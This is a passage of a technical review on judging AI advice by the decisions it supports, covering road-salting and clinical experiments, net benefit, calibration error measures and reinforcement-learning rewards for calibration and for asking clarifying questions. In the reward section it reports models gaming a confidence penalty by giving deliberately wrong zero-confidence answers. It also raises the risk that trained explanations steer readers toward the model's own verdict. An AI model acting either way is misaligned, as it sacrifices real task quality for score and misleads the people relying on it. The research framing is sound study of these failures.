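Weather researchers have tested similar information on people who had to act on it. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above 1/6 (about 17%). Students who did well earned real money.

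In the first experiment, all 304 students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw a recommendation based on the 17% threshold. LeClerc measured how much more the students' choices would cost on average than the best possible choices. Among the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts, the extra cost was $330 a night with the temperature alone, $293 with the recommendation, $223 with the percentage and $205 with the number of days. The percentage improved their decisions by about 0.8 standard deviations, while the recommendation made no significant difference. Among the 134 who started with less accurate forecasts, no format was significantly better than another.

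Percentages worked badly just above the threshold. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance may have seemed too low to act on. Only two of the 155 students who saw the chance of frost in either form described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty, a comparison they wouldn't need to make if the warning gave the flip point.

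A second experiment, with 169 students, tested part of this idea. One group learned that the recommendations followed a 17% threshold, and why. Their choices did not cost significantly less than those of students who saw the recommendation without the explanation, or who saw only the temperature. But the group that got the explanation never saw the chance of frost for each night, so they couldn't tell how close it was to 17%.

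In a third experiment, with 178 students, showing a recommendation together with the percentage chance of frost improved decisions by about one standard deviation over showing the temperature alone. Students shown both still failed to salt 60% of the time when the chance of frost was just above the threshold for salting, which they had not been told.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, ran a similar game with 240 students over 100 rounds. In each round, players could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. The price was 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest. Because the risk averaged 50%, the best choice without a forecast was to pay 25 but not 75. The table gives the share of rounds in which players made the best choice given that round's risk:

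| Information shown | When the usual choice was best | When the other choice was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 22–28% |
| Probability | 78–81% | 88–94% |
| Recommendation | 86–87% | 62–68% |
| Both | 83% | 82–91% |

Recommendations worked best when they confirmed what players would have done anyway, and probabilities when players had to do something else. A fragility warning is meant to make readers reconsider their usual choice, so it should probably include the probability.

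Of these experiments, Bolton and Katok's second study, with 118 students, comes closest to testing whether it helps to tell people when a recommendation would flip. One group saw the recommendation, the probability and the rule connecting them, so they could work out that the best choice changed at 75%. They did no better than players who saw the recommendation and probability without the rule.

This is weak evidence against fragility warnings. The rule appeared in the instructions rather than beside each recommendation, and players had to work out the flip point themselves. The probability was also exact, so players had nothing more to learn about it. A fragility warning is most useful to someone who can still ask a question before acting, which nobody in these experiments could do.

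### Experiments with prediction sets and confidence

Other experiments have tested ways of showing uncertainty that don't include a flip point. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks, such as naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds. Some people had no help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal prediction set. This is a list of answers that gets longer when the model is less certain and contains the right answer a stated percentage of the time, such as 94%.

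People shown conformal sets were 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations more accurate than people shown lists of three answers. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer answers to consider, because the sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers. On two of the three tasks, people shown the sets were still less accurate than the model's top answer.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports more mixed results from 600 people. For easy photographs, the sets were no better than the model's top answer or its top ten, and sometimes worse. They were more helpful for distorted photographs unlike those the model had learned from, but they could be very long, averaging about 90 labels in one group of difficult, distorted photographs.

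Even a short prediction set can be a poor guide to action. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a reader can weigh a calibrated probability against the harm each error would do, but a prediction set doesn't show how likely each item is. To be right 95% of the time for patients like A and for patients like B, a set would have to contain both "ill" and "well" for each, so the doctor would see the same set for two patients who need different treatment.

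Leaving uncertainty out can also mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' standard explanations. The people's confidence was much less well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

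### What patients want to know

Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a type of cancer, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival. The member thought that knowing the uncertainty around that figure might have changed the patient's treatment, and would have helped those involved weigh its benefits against its side effects. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of such uncertainty.

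The same person accepted that some patients would not want this information, and asked whether a prediction's certainty matters if only one treatment is available. That is a good reason to tell patients plainly when nothing plausible would change the advice.

These are the views of a few people who advise researchers. More information may not help every patient. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids recommends caution, because uncertainty about a risk can be upsetting and hard to understand. Riley and colleagues also cite a review that concluded people's reactions may depend on their personality, their values and how someone explains the uncertainty to them.

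The road-salting experiments give some evidence that numbers can increase trust. On a five-point scale, students rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.6 when they saw a percentage and 2.1 when they saw only the temperature. But a chance of frost is easier to understand than doubt about whether a risk is 5% or 30%, and patients facing a serious illness may not respond as students playing a game did. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, notes that it is unclear whether everyone can use probabilities even in weather forecasts.

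A system could reduce confusion by giving patients the practical message first and the numbers if they ask. Patient A would read, "We recommend treatment whatever your family history." Patient B would read, "We recommend treatment only if one of your parents had this disease. Did either of them have it?" Both messages are easier to understand than an interval, but none of the experiments above tested this kind of wording.

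### The cost of too many warnings

A system that warned about every recommendation would never miss a possible flip, but readers might learn to ignore it. In the first road-salting experiment, almost 60% of the recommendations to salt came on nights when it didn't freeze. On average, students stopped following the advice after only three nights.

LeClerc studied these false alarms in another experiment with 388 students, which LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, also describe. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%. The advice followed a different threshold for each group, and some groups also saw the chance of frost:

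| Threshold for advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt (out of 60) | False alarms | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students made the worst decisions when the advice was to salt almost every night. But giving fewer warnings was not a good solution. Raising the threshold for advising salt from 20% to 30% brought no significant improvement for students who saw only the advice. With a 40% threshold, anyone who followed the advice exactly would have paid about $1,138 a night on average, more than the $1,000 cost of salting every night.

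Showing the chance of frost helped more, improving decisions by about 0.9 standard deviations at the 20% threshold. Without the probability, the average cost was above $1,000 at every threshold, so students would have done better to ignore the forecasts and always salt.

Bolton and Katok also found that false alarms made players less likely to follow a forecast that favoured the less usual choice. The effect was stronger when players saw a recommendation without a probability. Explaining the rule behind the recommendation reduced the effect a little, but not as much as showing the probability.

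People may be more patient when the danger is real. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again in a later emergency. But when Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents did not obey mandatory evacuation orders.

Even a justified fragility warning will often seem unnecessary afterwards. Most patients like B will answer that neither parent had the disease, and their doctors will follow the system's original recommendation. B's report includes the 28% figure so that doctors expect this and keep asking patients about their parents.

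A system can limit its warnings to cases where the answer is worth more than the effort of getting it. B's family history easily justifies a short question. If B had only a 2% chance of being at higher risk, the system might do better to omit the warning and just recommend no treatment.

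## Scoring probabilities by the decisions they support

B's report is useful only if its risk estimates of 5%, 12% and 30% are accurate enough to base a choice on. The usual tests measure how far, on average, a system's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. For a system that gives advice, a more informative test measures how much people gain or lose by acting on those probabilities.

### The cost-loss model

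Weather forecasters have long judged forecasts this way. In their cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work from 1952 and 1977, a user can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. Going unprotected costs L times the probability of the event on average, so the user should protect when:

probability of the event > C / L

For example, if protection costs a tenth of the loss, Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) advises acting when the probability is above 0.1. This is the same decision threshold as before. Protecting needlessly wastes C, and failing to protect when it is needed loses L − C more than protecting would have, so the general formula gives C/(C + L − C), or C/L. Patient B's error costs of 1 and 4 correspond to C = 1 and L = 5.

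To find out what a forecast is worth, forecasters compare it with the cheaper of two strategies that need no forecast, always protecting and never protecting:

Relative economic value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that saves nothing scores 0. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 a night and ice on an unsalted road costs $5,000, so the threshold for salting is a 0.20 probability of ice. Ice forms on 10 nights out of 100. Never salting costs $50,000, always salting costs $100,000, and following a perfect forecast would cost $10,000. A real forecast puts the probability above 0.20 on 20 nights, and ice forms on 8 of those nights and on 2 of the others. Following it costs 20 × $1,000 + 2 × $5,000, or $30,000. That saves $20,000 compared with never salting, half of the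 $40,000 a perfect forecast would save, so the forecast scores 0.5.

Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that the same forecast can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. With a probability, each user can apply their own threshold instead of getting the same yes or no as everyone else.

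Published values can overstate how useful a forecast is. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, both try many probability cut-offs for each cost-loss ratio and report the best result. Suppose the road forecast had given a probability of 15% on the 20 riskier nights and 1% on the rest. A manager who took those probabilities literally would never salt, so the forecast would be worth nothing, but this method would find the 15% cut-off and report a value of 0.5. The road-icing paper therefore describes its figures as potential value. In *GenCast*, the search also includes the options of always protecting and never protecting, so no forecast can score below zero, even one that would make its users worse off. An AI system's recommendation already applies a threshold, so its score should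 use that threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Clinical researchers use a similar measure called net benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the formula for n patients and a decision threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (t / (1 − t)) × (false positives / n)

True positives are the ill patients the model would recommend treating, and false positives are the healthy ones. At a threshold of 0.20, each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive, because a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

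Two models estimate risk for the same 1,000 patients like B. One leaves out family history and gives everyone a risk of 12%, while the other includes it and gives each patient 5% or 30%. At a threshold of 0.20, doctors using the first model treat nobody. Doctors using the second treat the 280 patients at higher risk (84 ill and 196 healthy), so its net benefit is 0.084 − 0.25 × 0.196, or 0.035. This is as good as finding 35 ill patients in every 1,000 without treating anyone needlessly. Multiplying by 4, the loss from a missed case, gives 0.14, the value of B's family history calculated earlier.

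A decision curve shows the net benefit at a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one:

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Model without family history | Model with family history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.062 |
| 0.20 | −0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.40 | −0.467 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Family history improves decisions only at thresholds between 0.05 and 0.30. Outside that range, both models lead to the same advice for every patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, report that many people misunderstand decision curves, and suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". The threshold is a preference because it expresses how bad someone considers each error.

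Millard and colleagues also suggest plotting the highest net benefit the model could achieve with corrected probabilities. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit lost to poor calibration at each threshold.

### Why average calibration error misleads

The most common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, group the cases by their stated probability, find the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps:

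ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |stated probability − observed frequency|

The table shows four models, each applied to 1,000 patients with a decision threshold of 0.20. Advice counts as wrong if the other option would be better at the observed frequency. With losses of 1 and 4 for the two types of error, the loss from wrong advice is five times the distance between the observed frequency and 0.20.

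| Stated risk | Observed frequency | ECE | Patients given wrong advice | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 for everyone | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 for everyone | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 for 50 patients, accurate for the rest | 0.50 for those 50 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.075 |

The largest calibration error does no harm because 0.50 and 0.80 are both far above the threshold. An error of 0.02 is also harmless at 0.40, but it reverses the advice for every patient when the threshold lies between the stated and the true risk. In the last row, the average does not show a serious error that affects only 5% of patients.

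A very low ECE is still reassuring. Advice is wrong only if the threshold lies between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so the average loss in this example is at most five times the ECE. But the ECE doesn't show how much of that possible loss occurs, or how many recommendations are wrong.

### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a company that sells one prediction model to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and costs. They call predictions decision calibrated for a set of decision makers if the losses that the predictions imply match the losses that actually occur:

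E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

Here p̂ is the prediction, δ is the rule that turns it into an action, and ℓ is the loss from that action. Y is the real outcome, Ŷ is a simulated outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities, and E is an average over all patients. The equation must hold for every pairing of a loss function in the set with a rule that is best for some loss function in the set.

This guarantees that no hospital in the set can reduce its average loss by switching to a rule designed for another hospital's costs, and that each can calculate its average loss before it knows the outcomes. The second guarantee fails for the first model in the table above. Its stated risk of 0.50 implies an average loss of 0.50 per patient from needless treatment, but the actual loss is 0.20. The model's advice is right, but its stated risk would mislead a hospital that used it to plan a budget.

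Zhao and colleagues tested their method on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat, and its real losses were generally much higher than the model's probabilities implied. After recalibration, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three possible actions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main gain was in predicting losses.

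Decision calibration is most useful when there are many possible diagnoses. The data needed to check every combination of predicted probabilities grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses, but decision calibration needs far less if each hospital chooses among a limited number of actions. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends both guarantees to people who make decisions after reading text from a language model.

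Not everyone needs both guarantees. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system in Wisconsin that predicts whether pupils will graduate from high school on time. Its probabilities don't match the real graduation rates, even on average within its three risk categories. But pupils in the "high risk" category graduate less often than the others. That may be enough for a school deciding whom to help first, but not for one that needs to know how many pupils will drop out. Derr and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no single right definition of calibration.

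### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, count only the losses that better calibration would have prevented. For a single decision, they replace each stated probability q with the observed frequency q̂ and calculate how much better the user would have done:

Loss for one decision = average of [U(a(q̂), y) − U(a(q), y)]

U is the user's payoff, y is the outcome, and a(q) is the best action if the probability is q. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest value of this loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

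In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is above 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what they do. But someone with a threshold of 39% would carry an umbrella every day, including the days when the real chance is 20%. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, that person would lose about 0.16 a day on average, so the CDL is at least 0.16.

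The CDL therefore limits how much users can lose on average by taking the forecasts at face value instead of using corrected forecasts. The limit applies to any user whose payoffs are between 0 and 1, even one the forecaster knows nothing else about. Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.02 means a CDL between 0.0004 and 0.04. A hospital that knows its own payoffs can calculate the loss for its own decision instead of relying on this worst case.

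### Estimating these losses from data

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) require a measure of calibration to be testable, meaning that researchers can estimate it from a limited sample, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions.

The ECE and the CDL are actionable but generally not testable. Testing fails when a model gives almost every patient a different probability, such as 0.1137 or 0.1142. Each group of patients with the same probability then contains only one patient, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated model with probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 will have a measured CDL of at least 1/9 in a sample of any size, although its real CDL is zero.

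Another measure, the distance to calibration, has the opposite problem. It is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. Researchers can estimate it reliably, but it can be tiny even when the predictions lead to bad decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. Changing every forecast to 50% would make them calibrated, so the distance is only about 0.01 percentage points. Yet someone with a decision threshold of 50% would make the wrong choice every day.

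Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error:

Cutoff calibration error = largest value of |E[(Y − p) × 1(p is in I)]| over all intervals I

Here p is the stated probability, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and 1(…) is 1 for predictions inside the interval and 0 otherwise. Ranges of predictions contain enough cases to estimate an average, but the guarantee covers only corrections that keep the predictions in the same order. Rossellini and colleagues consider this reasonable because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

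*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally which kinds of correction researchers can test for. These include order-preserving corrections, and the paper gives guarantees for isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that finds the best order-preserving correction. Rossellini and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the cutoff error can be after isotonic regression. They found a case where the error remains after Platt scaling, a popular alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, however much data there is. This is a reason to prefer isotonic regression when there is enough data to fit it.

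Bairaktari and colleagues ask users to round the predictions before acting on them, which avoids the need to restrict the corrections. For any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most four times their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). In one of their simulations with 1,000 cases, the SCDL was 0.08, so the predictions would be rounded to sixteenths and the loss would be at most 0.32. For patients like B, whose losses range from 0 to 4, that limit becomes 1.28 per patient, but treating everyone could never lead to a loss of more than 1 per patient. The guarantee is therefore too loose to be useful to a clinic, although the SCDL may still help to compare models.

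They also tested the measures on a model whose predictions they had deliberately reversed, so that high risks became low ones. The cutoff error no longer tracked the users' losses, but the SCDL still tracked them moderately well. Few developers would deploy a model like that, so this weakness of the cutoff error may rarely matter. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and says it meets both requirements.

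Much of the difficulty comes from trying to protect every possible user against every possible error. A clinic with a fixed threshold of 0.20 can estimate its net benefit by counting true and false positives. It can also check whether the observed frequency is below 0.20 among patients its system would leave untreated and above 0.20 among those it would treat.

### The case for generic calibration

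A developer who scored a system only at its current threshold could produce probabilities that mislead users with other thresholds. Suppose the model that uses family history gave risks of 15% and 90% instead of 5% and 30%. At a threshold of 0.20, its advice and its net benefit of 0.035 would be unchanged. But a clinic with a threshold of 0.10 would treat everyone, and its net benefit would fall from 0.062 to 0.022. A clinic with a more dangerous treatment and a threshold of 0.40 would treat the 280 people at higher risk, and its net benefit would fall from zero to −0.047.

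*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a theorem that people can do no better than to treat calibrated predictions as correct, whatever decision they face. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how harmful each kind of error would be to each user. This matters for a general-purpose AI system, whose users may include a cautious patient and a hospital with a tight budget.

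Fragility warnings also need probabilities that are accurate away from the current threshold. At a risk of 30%, the flip point for the cost of untreated disease is 2.3, but a model that estimated this risk at 90% would put the flip point at 0.11. Even for a clinic that treats only patients like B, the plausible costs of 3 to 6 give thresholds from 0.25 down to 0.14. The developer should check calibration across at least that range.

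Averaging a model's performance over all thresholds requires giving each threshold a weight. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5, but most clinical thresholds are closer to 0 or 1. Weighting by the number of patients at each threshold isn't enough, because some decisions matter more than others. In one of the paper's examples, half the patients face a trivial decision with a threshold of 10%, and the other half face a life-or-death decision with a threshold of 11%. Counting both halves equally would hide how well the model supports the life-or-death decision.

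A company that sells predictions to unknown users should therefore aim for generic calibration. Each clinic should check the net benefit at its own threshold before relying on the predictions, because even a perfectly calibrated model, such as the one that ignores family history, may be useless.

### Why these scores miss fragile cases

All these measures are averages over many cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration lets a company make promises to a hospital about its patients as a group, but doesn't let the hospital promise any one patient a good decision.

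Suppose two systems each give 1,000 patients like B a risk of 12% and advise against treatment. The first also tells doctors to ask about the patients' parents, while the second gives no warning. Both have an ECE and a CDL of zero. Their probabilities imply a loss of 0.48 per patient, and the 120 untreated cases produce exactly that loss. Their net benefit is zero at a threshold of 0.20. The two systems get the same scores, although only the first could help doctors find the 280 patients who would be better off with treatment.

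The first system would score higher on net benefit only if doctors asked the question and the evaluation used the updated risks of 5% and 30%. Even then, a system that also asked patient A the same question for no reason would not score lower. To score the warnings themselves, a developer could take patients whose family history is known, hide it from the system, and count how often the system asks about it for patients like B and for patients like A.

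## Training systems to give the warning

Developers can train systems to warn readers about fragile recommendations. Training should reward a warning only when it does the reader more good than harm, so developers first have to work out when that is.

### When a warning pays

A warning takes time to read, and the check it recommends takes time or money. Call the total burden on the reader c, and suppose the check always reveals the decisive fact. The warning is then worth giving only if learning that fact avoids an expected loss greater than c. As calculated earlier, the avoided loss is 0.14 for patient B, 0.025 for patient C and zero for patient A, where 1 is the harm of a needless treatment. If c is 0.05, the system should warn only about B.

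Some readers will skip the check, and even a correct warning may not be worth giving if most readers ignore it. Suppose half of B's doctors ask about the parents, and the burden of asking is 0.04. The warning then saves 0.5 × (0.14 − 0.04), or 0.05 per patient, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of reading it is less than 0.05.

### What different rewards teach

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind that scored well. Suppose a system can ask about a patient's parents before it answers. The table shows how much asking would raise its average score under three different rewards:

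| Reward | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a correct diagnosis | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, minus the squared error of the stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
| Less harm to the patient | 0 | 0.14 | 0.025 |

The most likely diagnosis for B is "well" whether the risk is 5% or 30%, so asking can't make the diagnosis more accurate. Asking about A raises accuracy from 55% to 75%. If the system lost 0.05 points for each question, the first two rewards would train it to ask about A and not B. The third would train it to ask only about B, which is the right policy.

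### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The first reward also encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". The second reward is a common remedy. A model that states a confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its average score is highest when it states p, and that average is p². The reward therefore encourages the model to state its confidence accurately and to be right more often.

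Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rewards of this kind on three small language models in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Rewarding only correct answers left the models most overconfident. The combined reward gave Qwen 2.5, the model they tested most widely, good calibration and almost the same accuracy on one set of maths problems.

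Too heavy a confidence penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the penalty counts double, an honest model's average score is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model can then do better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero. Tan and colleagues found this happening on reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts. Accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell almost to zero.

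A reward for accurate fragility warnings would have the same flaw if a system could earn it by giving bad advice and correctly warning that the advice might flip. The reward also has to depend on the quality of the recommendation.

Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward without this flaw is, apart from an added constant, a weighted average of scores on quizzes with different penalties for wrong answers, like the ones Wang and colleagues set. The choice of reward determines how much weight each penalty gets. A developer who trains for calibration therefore makes an assumption about how serious errors are, even if no prompt mentions penalties.

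This approach has also had some success with forecasts of real events. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated. Another model learned from tens of thousands of questions based on news stories, but nobody has yet tested it in expert tournaments or with real money. Better probabilities make flip points and flip probabilities more accurate, but by themselves they give a model little reason to ask about B.

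### Rewards for the reader's decision

An early attempt to train for readers came in 2024, when *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* rewarded text that let readers make calibrated forecasts. More recent work rewards the decision directly. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text. A language model, Qwen 3.6, listed features to look for but did not give a verdict. The training had three steps:

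1. Collect 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers who had seen lists of this kind.
2. Train a small predictor of what a person will decide after reading a given text and list.
3. Reward the language model for lists that the predictor expects to lead people to the right answer.

The researchers then tested the lists on another 1,277 people. Readers were right 63.8% of the time with the new method's lists and 50.2% with no list. With lists from models trained to give correct answers, or to write explanations that people prefer, they were right at most 55.2% of the time. In a second task, readers guessed a US politician's party from a speech. They were right 61.7% of the time with the new method and 50.7% with the speech alone.

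The 55.2% came from a version that replaced the volunteers in step 1 with a language model. Given the same explanations, the model was right 76% of the time and real people were right 51% of the time, so the model was a poor guide to what would help people. This is a reason to be cautious about any system trained on simulated users.

Some of the gain may have come from lists that hinted at the answer. After training, 81% of the lists for AI-written texts pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. No group saw the model's own verdict, so the study can't show whether the lists were more useful than the verdict alone. A model that has learned to steer readers toward its answer will also mislead them when that answer is wrong. A fragility warning is less likely to do this if it names a fact that the reader can check.

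The experiments also counted both kinds of error equally. The method allows for unequal costs, and training a medical system would require them.

The reward should also account for the effort of checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that informative advice can make final decisions worse, because people who receive it may rationally check less. Suppose the effort of asking about the parents counts as a loss of 0.10 for B's doctor. Without advice, the doctor asks, because the answer is worth 0.14. An AI system then refines the 28% chance that a patient like B is at higher risk to 40% for three in five of these patients and 10% for the rest. The doctor stops asking the patients at 10%, because their answers are worth only 0.05.

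The average harm from treatment decisions rises from 0.34 to 0.36. When the doctor's time spent asking is included, the total falls from 0.44 to 0.42, so the advice is an improvement overall. But the doctor saves time while the patients bear the extra harm. A developer should therefore measure how often readers check, as well as what they decide.

### Learning when to ask

Several groups have trained models to ask questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents one such method, CIGAsk. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?", learned nothing useful and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

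CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual one for a good final answer:

- **Information gain** scores each question. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is based on the logarithm of the ratio.
- **An ambiguity bonus** scores the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for answering one directly.

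The researchers tested each part on financial questions with a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows F1, which measures how well the answer's words match the correct ones and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Asks when request is ambiguous | Asks when request is clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Plus reward for the final answer | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |
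| Plus information gain | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Plus ambiguity bonus instead | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Plus both | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and information gain mainly made its questions more useful. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the model being trained, rather than a frozen copy, scored the questions.

Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so the 26% rate would lead to many unnecessary questions. The model would ask about roughly 36 of every 100 requests, and about 22 of those 36 would already be clear. On two sets of general knowledge questions, it asked much less often, about 6% and 9% of the time.

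Neither added reward measures whether the answer would change a decision. The records of A and B both lack a family history, so labelling either one "incomplete" would earn the bonus. The reward for information gain would be higher for A, as was the forecasters' measure of changes in belief.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) comes closest to rewarding what matters for a warning, which is whether the missing information would help to make the choice. In its example, two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking about a deadline helps the system choose between them, while asking which airline the user prefers only reveals something about the user.

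Their method starts several copies of a conversation from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In some copies the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

The agent learns from these results, and a separate controller learns to predict the value of each question. In use, the controller asks the available question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The comparison has to continue throughout training, because a question becomes less valuable if the agent gets better at managing without it. When the researchers stopped updating the controller, average scores fell by 1 to 7 points.

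With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It succeeded on 64% of travel tasks, compared with 50% for the best alternative, although its lead in some other settings was under one point. In all six settings where the researchers compared the two methods, choosing questions by information gain during training gave lower scores than choosing them by predicted value. In two of the six, it also gave lower scores than using no guidance.

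On tasks with missing information, CLEAT still obtained everything it needed only 35% of the time. It also chose its questions from a ready-made list, and its users were simulated. Real conversations can't restart from the same point, so a hospital could not easily collect this training data from patients.

Training can also make a system ask less. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of agents doing customer service tasks. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the agents' success rate from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 and raised the rate to 17.8%. The simulated users in training had to reveal information only in reply to specific questions, because with more helpful users the model could have earned the reward by asking vague questions.

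### Training a model to act on its own beliefs

A system that asks good questions can still misuse the answers. The example of the student who failed every first-year course comes from an October 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues tried to teach small models the whole decision procedure. They took 10 cases from each of 20 datasets, covering areas such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. They combined each case with five pairs of error costs, which gave decision thresholds ranging from 0.091 to 0.909. They also described each decision in eight ways, for example as a choice about insurance, a bet or a guaranteed payment.

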